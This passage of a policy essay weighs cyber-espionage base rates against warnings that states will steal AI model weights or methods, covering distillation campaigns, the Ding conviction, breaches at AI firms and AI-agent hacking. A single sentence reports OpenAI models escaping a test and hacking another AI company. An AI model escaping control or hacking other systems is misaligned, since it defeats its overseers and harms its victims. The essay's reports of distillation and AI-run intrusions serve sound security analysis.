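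The earlier article claimed that a state was 600 times more likely to suffer a terrorist attack than a cyberattack. That comparison is unfair to those who warned about cyberattacks. Terrorists usually want publicity and spies avoid it, so a count of news reports will catch most terrorism but much less spying.

Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, measured how long attacks by or against the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand took to become public. He argued that unreported attacks probably resemble those that surfaced most slowly, which are the least likely to be the work of criminals and other non-state hackers or to shut systems down. The missing incidents would therefore be disproportionately state operations to steal or alter information. He concluded that this casts serious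 doubt on whether researchers have measured restraint correctly.

According to *A Tale of Two Cybers*, security companies report on only some threats, publish only part of what they see, and neglect attacks on campaigning organisations that cannot afford expensive protection. Lindsay thought such organisations were among China's main targets. Companies also stop publishing statistics when they choose to, which left several questions in the Metaculus tournament without answers.

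These omissions weaken the skeptics' claims about restraint in spying much more than their claims about catastrophe, because nobody can hide a long national blackout.

### How long it took to find out

Farrell (2013), in *What's the Real Cybersecurity Risk?*, pointed out that the public might never hear of some of the most interesting attacks, such as secret access prepared for a war that never comes. Volt Typhoon was this kind of attack, but it came to light after at least four years.

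| Case | Earliest known intrusion | Became public | Gap | When US officials publicly blamed a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | July 2012; main theft from July 2014 | Mid-2015 | About 3 years | June 2015 |
| Equifax | Spring 2017 | Summer 2017 | A few months | February 2020 |
| NotPetya | By May 2017, at the Ukrainian software company | June 2017 | Weeks; victims noticed the attack itself within hours | February 2018 |
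| SolarWinds | January 2019 | December 2020 | Nearly 2 years | January 2021 |
| Volt Typhoon | 2019 or earlier | May 2023 | At least 4 years | May 2023 |
| Salt Typhoon | 2019 or earlier | Autumn 2024 | About 5 years or more | Autumn 2024 |

The median gap is about two and a half years. That is probably too low for state spying in general, because the median can't include operations that nobody has found. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* also describes research that found breaches are taking longer to surface.

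On 1 January 2020, all six operations had begun, but US officials had publicly blamed a state for only two of them, OPM and NotPetya. The Equifax breach still looked as though it might be an ordinary crime. A careful scorer would have judged that the skeptics were doing well, without knowing about SolarWinds or either Typhoon campaign. Lindsay was unluckier, because when he published his brief in May 2015, OPM had already found its intruder but the public did not yet know.

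Any verdict on access is therefore provisional. New discoveries can show that states were stealing more than skeptics supposed, but they rarely show that a known theft did not happen. Operations that began in the past two or three years may still be largely undetected. The delay in discovery does not help McConnell's case, because the catastrophe he predicted would have been obvious at once.

### How often each kind of claim has come true

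A base rate is how often claims of a given kind have proved true, or events of a given kind have happened. The ranges below rest on very few cases, and they are not directly comparable because each row counts something different.

| Claim | Range | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0% so far; a true rate of up to about 16% a year is possible | No case in nearly 17 years |
| Coercion | 0–33% | Three cases, one disputed |
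| Access | 40–100% | Five warnings: two confirmed and three open |
| Payoff | 0–25% visible to the public | Four thefts, one with fairly good evidence of use |

No publicly known state cyber operation since McConnell's testimony has killed people or crippled a country on the scale of a war. That doesn't prove the risk is zero, since even a 16% chance every year would leave about a 5% chance of 17 years without such an attack. This calculation assumes that every year is equally dangerous, but the most serious scenarios in the warnings involve a war between major powers, which these years did not include. Johansmeyer's figures imply that a state operation short of catastrophe does at least $800 million of damage about once every nine years.

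The coercion figure includes three attempts to put pressure on another government: NotPetya, China's apparent hint in Geneva about Volt Typhoon, and Stuxnet. The first two produced no visible concession. Whether Stuxnet helped bring Iran to negotiate is still in dispute, so either zero or one of the three succeeded. If NotPetya was meant only to punish Ukraine, just two cases remain.

The five warnings about access are two from Clarke, Panetta's statement that intruders had reached control systems, Rogers's that foreign states could shut down parts of the grid, and Brenner's that public information understated the problem. Later events bore out Clarke's warning about software and Brenner's about hidden break-ins. The other three remain open, so the number that were right is between two and five. Volt Typhoon's access to a control system makes Panetta's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm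 it for 2012. The six cases can't be used to estimate the share of warnings that were right, because all of them involved successful access and were chosen partly for that reason.

The four thefts scored for payoff are OPM, Equifax, SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon. There is fairly good evidence that China used stolen data to identify CIA officers, but it's unclear how much the OPM files contributed, so either none or one of the four has a known payoff. The true number could be as high as four, because a spy service that is using stolen files well has good reason to hide it.

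## What has been taken from AI developers so far

Unlike most older warnings about state hacking, one of the best-known warnings about AI theft gave a deadline, which has now passed. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that American developers would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.

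Since then, according to American companies and agencies, Chinese companies have copied abilities from American models on a very large scale. A jury has also convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Neither development fits his prediction well. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading model.

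### Who warned of what

Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of both model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the methods that let a company train a better model. He thought a copy of GPT-4, one of the best models of the time, would do little for China without the methods used to train it. He expected weights to be worth far more in a few years, when a model might be able to do AI research by itself. But he thought the methods needed protection immediately, because companies were already inventing them.

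He estimated that better methods made the same amount of computing about three times as effective each year. At that rate, stealing two years of methods would be equivalent to having ten times as many chips. He estimated that American chip export controls perhaps tripled Chinese costs, so a leak could easily cancel them out.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's evidence in *Situational Awareness* was about weak defences and capable spies. He wrote that thousands of people could see the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where even level 4 gave only a chance of stopping the most capable states. His examples of what spies could do included the OPM theft and malicious code in software updates. He cited only one case of theft from an AI company, which led to an arrest at Google. He also quoted the investor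 Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research but offered no evidence.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers, and sorts attackers into five classes. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The experts estimated which attackers could manage each method. These scores are rounded averages of opinion, although most of the methods had worked in real attacks on other kinds of system. The report does not forecast that a particular state will steal anything.

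RAND warned that if AI became much more capable within a few years, companies would need far better security than they were on course to have. The report focused on weights because stealing them saves so much money. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

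A follow-up RAND report lists 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, which RAND considers harder to protect than weights because many people know them. Aschenbrenner was more hopeful because he thought only dozens of people at each company needed the key details of any one breakthrough.

Two warnings from 2025 were more specific than most. In March, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code, and that spies were surely after them and might be succeeding. In April, the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* described China stealing the weights of the best American model in February 2027, as part of one plausible story and without giving odds for the theft.

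In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood told the House Select Committee on China that China was using both traditional espionage and methods unique to AI, and that these methods would escalate to the point where China's security services gave them substantial support.

| Warning | Who would take it | What | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | China | Training methods | June 2026 at the latest |
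| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | China or another state | Weights | No date, but most serious once models can do AI research |
| Andreessen, quoted in 2024 | China | Research and code | Already happening |
| RAND, 2024 | Any attacker, up to the most capable states | Weights | No date |
| Amodei, 2025 | Probably China | Training methods | Perhaps already happening |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | China | Weights of the best American model | February 2027, in a scenario |
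| Mahmood, 2026 | China, with growing state support | Models' abilities and other secrets | No date |

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer sends a strong model many carefully chosen questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the strong model grade the new model's work and use the grades in training.

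Developers often train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their own larger ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) calls the method legitimate but accuses three Chinese companies of using it illicitly on Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers who ran networks of fraudulent accounts. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of ordinary customers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would teach another model how to reach such answers.

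Anthropic made a bigger accusation in a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed February 2026 |
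| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed February 2026 |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |

The Alibaba figures come to about 640,000 exchanges a day, spread over almost 25,000 accounts. The average account sent only about 26 a day, no more than a keen programmer might, so a company has to look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic says it found accounts that shared payment methods and synchronized their requests, and that it traced some of them to particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

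Anthropic's post describes this evidence without reproducing it, apart from one approximate prompt. The company competes with the firms it accused and argued in the same post for the chip export controls that hold them back, so the skeptics' question about who gains from alarm applies here. But others have made similar accusations. OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek in February 2026, and according to Just Security, a law and policy website, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly tied to DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024.

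DeepSeek shocked the technology industry in January 2025 with a cheap model called R1. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the February total, so Anthropic's figures do little to explain its success. The company may have taken much more from other developers.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it has saved them a lot of time and money.

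There is good evidence that the campaigns happened, since the agencies' account agrees with what the companies reported. The claim that distillation is the core of the strategy is harder to assess. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 100 billion tokens from American models would be less than 1% of that. But a small number of good worked answers can make a big difference late in training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers.

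The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are also odd. It says the company distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, and R1 had been public since January. The list could make sense if it covers later updates to DeepSeek's models, but the period would still be wrong. The accusation may still be true, but the dates are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which company copied which models.

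China rejected the accusations. Its commerce ministry had already argued in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that Chinese models followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them. This argument is not very strong, because MiniMax's one-day switch suggests that a distiller can move fast. In September the ministry replied in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that distillation was common practice and that American companies distilled Chinese models too. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

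The ministry is right about the technique. But Anthropic had barred the buyers it describes, who allegedly used false accounts to get around the ban. Chinese companies, by contrast, publish the weights of many models for anyone to use.

### Whose act was it, and was it theft?

American officials have often accused China of stealing from AI developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a White House memo of 23 April by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. The next day the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to a cable described in Reuters' *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026).

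The evidence published so far is about companies. The advisory says only that the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness", which doesn't mean the government ordered them. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but it is challenging the listing, which in any case doesn't show who wanted Claude's answers. DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude to write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. This suggests DeepSeek was preparing to comply with Chinese censorship, which it would have to do without any special instruction.

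The distillers used a service that was on sale and lied about who they were, so distillation also lacks the break-in that defines a state cyber operation. Kevin Wolf, a former head of American export controls, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model "is not exporting the model". The advisory says the companies broke the developers' terms of use, which is a breach of contract. The false accounts may also amount to fraud. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, nevertheless calls the practice "theft via distillation". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai objects that Washington has stretched its old complaint about stolen intellectual property to cover distillation.

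A thief who stole a model's weights would have the whole model without training anything, and could remove its safeguards. A distiller gets a different model that is better at whatever the questions covered. Anthropic points out that a distiller also still needs chips and skilled engineers. Distillation therefore supports warnings that rivals will catch up cheaply, but it is little evidence of whether a state can get a terabyte-sized file out of a guarded data centre.

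Stopping distillation is awkward because developers also want to win customers. Toner (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, told senators that companies' efforts against misuse have had mixed success, partly because their products have to be easy to use. The three agencies suggest secretly giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers, which would also hurt honest customers suspected by mistake. Tighter rules on accounts have not solved the problem. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a House committee's finding that Chinese users kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries.

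### Employees who took files

The best-proven theft of AI assets for China's benefit did not involve hacking. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

For about a year from May 2022, Ding copied text from Google's internal files into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid Google's checks. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was starting an AI company in China. American prosecutors announced his arrest, the one Aschenbrenner cited, in March 2024.

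Ding took the files before Aschenbrenner wrote, so the case cannot count as a success for the forecast. The files also concerned chips and data centres, and included no model weights. American law defines economic espionage as stealing secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, whether or not that government asked for them. Ding had applied to a Shanghai talent programme and promised to help China build world-class computing power, which is good evidence that he wanted to please the state but not that it had sent him. The jury also didn't have to decide whether anyone in China had used the files, which Lindsay thought was usually the hardest step for thieves.

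Some departing employees are accused of taking secrets to American rivals instead. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. Insider theft is a danger to AI companies, but the public cases do not show that foreign states are usually behind it.

### Break-ins at AI companies

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and stole details about its technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government, and had not told the public or the FBI. Some of what the staff discussed may have been the kind of secret Aschenbrenner had in mind.

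Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the first intruders stole billing information and digital keys that give access to other systems. In the second breach, hackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, reached those machines through it, and stole internal data, invoices and AI datasets. Investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group that was after money, and Fireworks attributed the second to cybercriminals too.

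The second breach is more worrying for model weights, because the hackers went through a supplier to reach research machines, where a developer's models are likely to be. Attackers can also be AI systems. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reports that OpenAI's own systems escaped from a test in July and hacked into another AI company.

### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

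RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Its examples are a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers when somebody put the weights online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. No state is known to have been involved in either case, and the people responsible made the models public, whereas a spy service would have kept them secret.

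No government, company or news organisation has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The distillation campaigns are some evidence that the accused companies did not have the weights. A company with a copy of Claude could question it as often as it liked, without false accounts or resellers. Yet Alibaba's alleged operators were still paying for hundreds of thousands of exchanges a day in May 2026. But Chinese intelligence could have weights that it hasn't shared with Alibaba, or have copied an older model that was no longer worth imitating.

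Public evidence would probably point to distillation more than weight theft even if both were happening. Distillers have to send every question through the victim's computers, and an American developer that exposes them may win tougher rules against its rivals. Weights are large, which should make copying them easier to notice, as RAND points out, but a company that noticed would have Brenner's reasons for keeping quiet. Outsiders would see nothing if a state ran the stolen model in its own data centre.

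Theft of training methods is even harder to trace, since an engineer can simply remember them. Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore remains unconfirmed, though the lack of public evidence doesn't refute it. He thought stolen methods were the most likely way for China to stay competitive. Chinese companies have stayed competitive, but mostly through distillation, if the American agencies are right that it was the core of their strategy.

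## How far the cyber record should change the weight given to AI theft warnings

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole a leading AI model's weights, so anyone who hears a warning about such a theft has to decide how much to trust the person giving it. The Typhoon campaigns are a reason to trust such people more than skeptics did in 2015, but the catastrophe McConnell warned of has not happened, which is a reason to trust them less. Probability theory can show how much each of these facts should matter.

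### What it means to discount a warning

To discount a warning is to let it change one's estimate by less than its wording invites. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% gives odds of 30/70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the warning if the claim is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false.

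Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has copied a company's model weights. A habitual warner would raise the alarm in 90% of cases where this had happened and 80% of cases where it hadn't. The ratio is 1.125, so the alarm raises the estimate only to about 33%. A warner who speaks up only with particular evidence would do so in 50% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones. That ratio is 5, so the warning raises the estimate to about 68%. The starting figures are invented, but readers can check the arithmetic by imagining 100 such companies, 30 of which have had their weights copied.

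| | Habitual warner | Specific warner |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 30 companies that lost weights | 27 | 15 |
| Warnings about the 70 that did not | 56 | 7 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 27 of 83, or 33% | 15 of 22, or 68% |
| Chance of a theft when the warner is silent | 3 of 17, or 18% | 15 of 78, or 19% |

A warning from someone who warns habitually carries little information, but it isn't evidence of safety. Someone tired of these warnings may relax on hearing another, but the sensible response is to keep the risk estimate at about 30%, which is serious even without a warning.

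The rule applies to denials too. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusations of April 2026 "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. China would probably deny a true accusation as readily as a false one, so the denial should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the accusations are true.

Two specific warnings from separate sources would raise the 30% to about 91%, but a warning that only repeats another adds nothing. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in June that American progress in AI could strengthen China's security services, and cited the White House memo. The memo said the government had information about the distillation campaigns, but the passage that CNAS and PC Gamer quote gives no source for it. Anthropic had made accusations two months earlier. If the memo relied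 on what companies had reported, the three warnings together deserve about as much weight as one.

### Reasons to discount less

A warning about AI theft is a claim that someone can get in and copy something. The warners were most clearly wrong about catastrophe, which has little bearing on whether they are right about theft. The record contains five old warnings about access, and later events bore out two and contradicted none.

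The routes that attackers used against earlier victims also exist at AI developers. The OPM intruder logged in as a contractor, and the SolarWinds spies got in through a software update. AI developers also rely on suppliers, especially for training data. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that hackers had recently taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

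In another case, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic found a flaw that gave them a key to models outside their assigned work. They could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the flaw at its supplier only from an outside tip, in April 2026, and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take any weights or breach the company's core networks.

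Employees also have trusted access. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors, in the filing for its share sale, that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. Most warnings in such filings are routine, because companies list almost every danger they can imagine. This one carries more weight because it describes something that had already happened, and investors can sue over false statements. But it does not establish that a state sent the applicants.

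The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because state intrusions have often taken years to surface. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor group that worked for the state from May 2018 to June 2026 and had NASA and the US Senate on its target list. The Justice Department seized its web domains that August. If a theft of weights had a 20% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of a confirmed theft has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which lowers a 30% estimate that one has happened only to about 26%.

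### Reasons to keep discounting

The six hand-picked cases are not enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, which also depends on how often officials warn of intrusions that never happened.

Even a complete list of past cyber warnings would not settle how much weight to give warnings of AI theft. A false claim of secret access is almost impossible to expose, because nobody can prove that hackers were never in a network. The fact that no past warning about access has been proven false is therefore weaker evidence that such warnings are reliable.

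Many warners also gain from being believed. Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* reports a joint appeal in August 2026 for a global push on defence. OpenAI sells models that companies can use for that defence. Such a motive makes false alarms more likely without making a warner less likely to speak when the danger is real. If the specific warner in the example raised a false alarm in 30% of cases instead of 10%, the warning would lift the estimate to only 42%.

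Successful access also did not show that the thieves benefited. Of the four old thefts scored on whether the thieves benefited, at most one has fairly good evidence that they used what they stole. Someone could therefore believe every warning about access and still doubt the damage that the same people predict.

An AI developer can concentrate its defenses on one very valuable file, unlike the telephone companies that Salt Typhoon breached. Those hackers could choose among many carriers, and they found routers that had lacked available fixes for seven years. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's model weights. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, staff log in with hardware keys, and computers run only approved programs.

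Another control limits how fast data can leave the network. Toner thinks the weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes. A thief limited to ten megabytes a second would need about three and a half days to copy three terabytes, which gives a defender time to notice. The OPM intruders could steal personnel files without moving nearly as much data.

Companies guard their buildings as well. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put up tents and turnstiles inside its offices, and that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to visit its main AI laboratory.

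These precautions make the telephone companies a poor comparison, and SolarWinds is a better one. The spies behind it got into FireEye, a security company, and looked at Microsoft's source code. More recently, three researchers from a small firm in India broke into OpenAI with the help of a model from its rival Anthropic, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). An intruder can break into part of a company without reaching its model weights, so the argument from these precautions still holds for the parts they protect.

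According to rud.is, Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it uses more computing from providers whose security varies. The company also blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so outsiders cannot tell which ones have weaknesses.

### How large a change the record supports

The record is a good reason to stop treating official warnings about access as noise. Someone who used to give them a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 could reasonably move to 2 or 3. A ratio of 1.1 raises an estimate of 30% to 32%, while a ratio of 2 raises it to 46% and a ratio of 3 to 56%. These ratios are judgements, because nobody can calculate them while the rate of false alarms is unknown. A reader who thinks false claims of access are common could defend a smaller change.

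The extra weight an AI theft warning gets from the cyber record should depend on how closely it resembles the cyber warnings that proved right. CISA based its Volt Typhoon warning on its own work inside victims' networks and described what the hackers had done there. A speech that calls Chinese spying on AI companies inevitable does not gain credibility from CISA's investigations of water utilities.

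Specific warnings are also easier to check and correct. The NSA, CISA and FBI named particular companies and models in their September 2026 advisory, and without those names readers couldn't see that some of its dates don't fit. A vaguer advisory would have had no visible errors but would have deserved less attention.

The past cyber operations give little reason to put more or less weight on claims that stolen AI will bring a thief a lasting advantage, because we know what the attackers gained in so few cases. They give no reason to find warnings of AI-enabled catastrophe more credible.

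### What differs about AI assets

Lindsay's doubts about whether China could absorb what it stole apply very unevenly to what an AI developer owns.

| Asset | What a thief would copy | What the thief would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | One very large file | Chips and software to run it |
| Training methods | Sometimes a few sentences | Chips, data and engineers |
| Training data | Huge collections of text, examples and ratings | Chips, methods and engineers |
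| Chip designs | Design files | An advanced chip factory |

Chip designs are most like the jet engines that China could study but not reproduce. Toner points out that the designs are of limited use without the most advanced factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Model weights are least like the engines, because the victim has already done the difficult work of training the model.

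A stolen model still needs chips to run, and American export controls limit how many advanced ones China can buy. That limit most affects a company that wants to sell the model to millions of customers. An intelligence service that wants it for a few hundred hackers or analysts would need far fewer chips, so a shortage protects American companies' markets better than it protects American secrets.

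Weights also lose value quickly, as MiniMax's one-day switch to a newer Claude model suggests. A state that wanted to keep up would have to steal repeatedly, and each theft would give the victim another chance to notice. But some stolen material would stay useful for longer. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threaten widely used encryption. Anyone who stole such a discovery, or a model able to repeat it, could benefit until organisations changed their encryption, and could also read messages they had collected earlier.

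A stolen model may therefore lose its value before the public hears of the theft. If discovery takes two or three years, as it often did with the older operations, confirmation will come too late to help anyone decide how well to protect that model.

Distillation may make breaking in unnecessary for some thieves, but how much they gain from it is disputed. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, while Toner told senators that it was unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason the companies keep up. She relied on public information five months before the advisory, so the agencies may know more. Just Security notes that outsiders struggle to measure how much a given campaign improves a model.

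Anthropic tried to measure what distillers gain from its model. To frustrate them, it replaces some of the model's written reasoning with a shorter paraphrase. It then trained other models on the resulting transcripts. Those models gained clearly less skill at programming and hacking than they would have without the paraphrasing, though the results for biology were mixed. The company admitted that the defence was "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around it. The experiment suggests that the detailed reasoning is a large part of what distillers are after.

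Distillation is a cheaper way to copy a model's abilities than stealing its weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it blocks distillers and checks customers more carefully. A fall in distillation would therefore be a reason to take warnings about weight theft more seriously.

### Are the old base rates out of date?

The old base rates for access come from years when skilled people did most of the hacking by hand. That has changed since 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* describes a Chinese state campaign that used Claude against more than 30 organisations, in which AI did up to 90% of the work. Fox Business reports that the hackers allegedly got into several of them.

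Anthropic wrote in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in seeming vigilant, but other companies have described similar attacks. The Israeli firm Dream studied one on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Lee writes that up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports a theft of passwords, keys and similar secrets from servers around the world.

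This changes how to read SolarWinds in particular. The labour required seems to have helped limit its operators to about a hundred victims, and AI agents that can enter and search networks on their own would loosen that limit. The agents could also read the files they stole, which would weaken Lindsay's point that a spy service can be overwhelmed by petabytes of stolen files, although nobody has publicly shown that Chinese intelligence uses AI this way at scale.

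So the old figures probably understate how often states will get into networks from now on. They may overstate how often a state is behind an intrusion, because criminals and amateurs can now do things that once suggested a government. Lee also argues that attribution is getting harder. American AI companies report some of the attacks that use their models, while the companies behind Chinese models do not, and Dream could not tell which model the attackers in Taiwan had used. A warning that names a state based only on the hackers' skill should count for less than it did in 2020.

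AI helps defenders as well. Anthropic, for instance, plans to have AI searching records of its own development work for signs of spies by January 2027. It is too early to know whether attackers or defenders will gain more at a well-protected laboratory, and the cases so far mostly involve ordinary organisations.

### Questions for a new warning

Five questions help to separate a specific warning from a habitual one:

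1. Which claim is it: that someone could get in, that someone has got in, that the thief will benefit, or that disaster will follow?
2. Which asset is at risk?
3. What evidence does the warner offer, and does it come from a separate source?
4. Who gains if people believe it?
5. What would prove it wrong?

One warning about AI theft came on 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to hackers from China and other states. Security reviews had placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal groups but cannot reliably stop a capable state.

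The claim is that a state could break in, and nobody quoted in the accounts of the article said that one had. As Gartzke argued, ability alone predicts little, so the report should raise the estimated chance of a theft by less than its tone suggests. For example, if there is a 60% chance of a serious attempt within a year, and the reviews raise its chance of success from 40% to 70%, the chance of a theft rises from 24% to 42%. The further claim that thieves could misuse the models catastrophically needs separate evidence.

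The asset is the weights. A good rating would have said little about the theft of training methods.

The evidence for the ratings comes from two unnamed people and from Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is a fair criticism of the exact level assigned, and Reuters also could not verify the report. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) recounts the same article in another newspaper, so it adds no weight.

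Anthropic's own statements are better evidence. Its August risk report said that its protections were not meant to stop state hackers with previously unknown attack methods, and that no leading developer had protections that strong. In May 2025 Anthropic had already changed its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Before that, it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it cannot promise a particular level of protection against future attackers. A company that depends on its customers' trust would have little reason to admit this if it weren't true, so the admission is strong evidence. It is direct evidence only about Anthropic, since the claim about OpenAI rests on Anthropic's account.

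The people quoted have something to gain. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies, and Anne Neuberger, the former White House cyber official, wants the government to require better security. RAND's 2024 report thanks Neuberger as a contributing expert, so her support is not a fully independent check on the report's scale. But the measures Rosen recommends, such as isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what staff can see, would slow the companies' work, which gives them a reason to play down the danger.

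The warning's best feature is that it can be proved wrong. Reviewers with full access could rate the companies again, or skilled testers using a state's methods could try to reach the model weights and fail. The rating should also become outdated as security improves. Anthropic aims to finish most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, but in October it said it would soon run some models in isolated environments. If it meets those targets and outside reviewers still place it at level 3, the warning will deserve more weight than it does now. We would learn very little from another year without a publicly confirmed theft.
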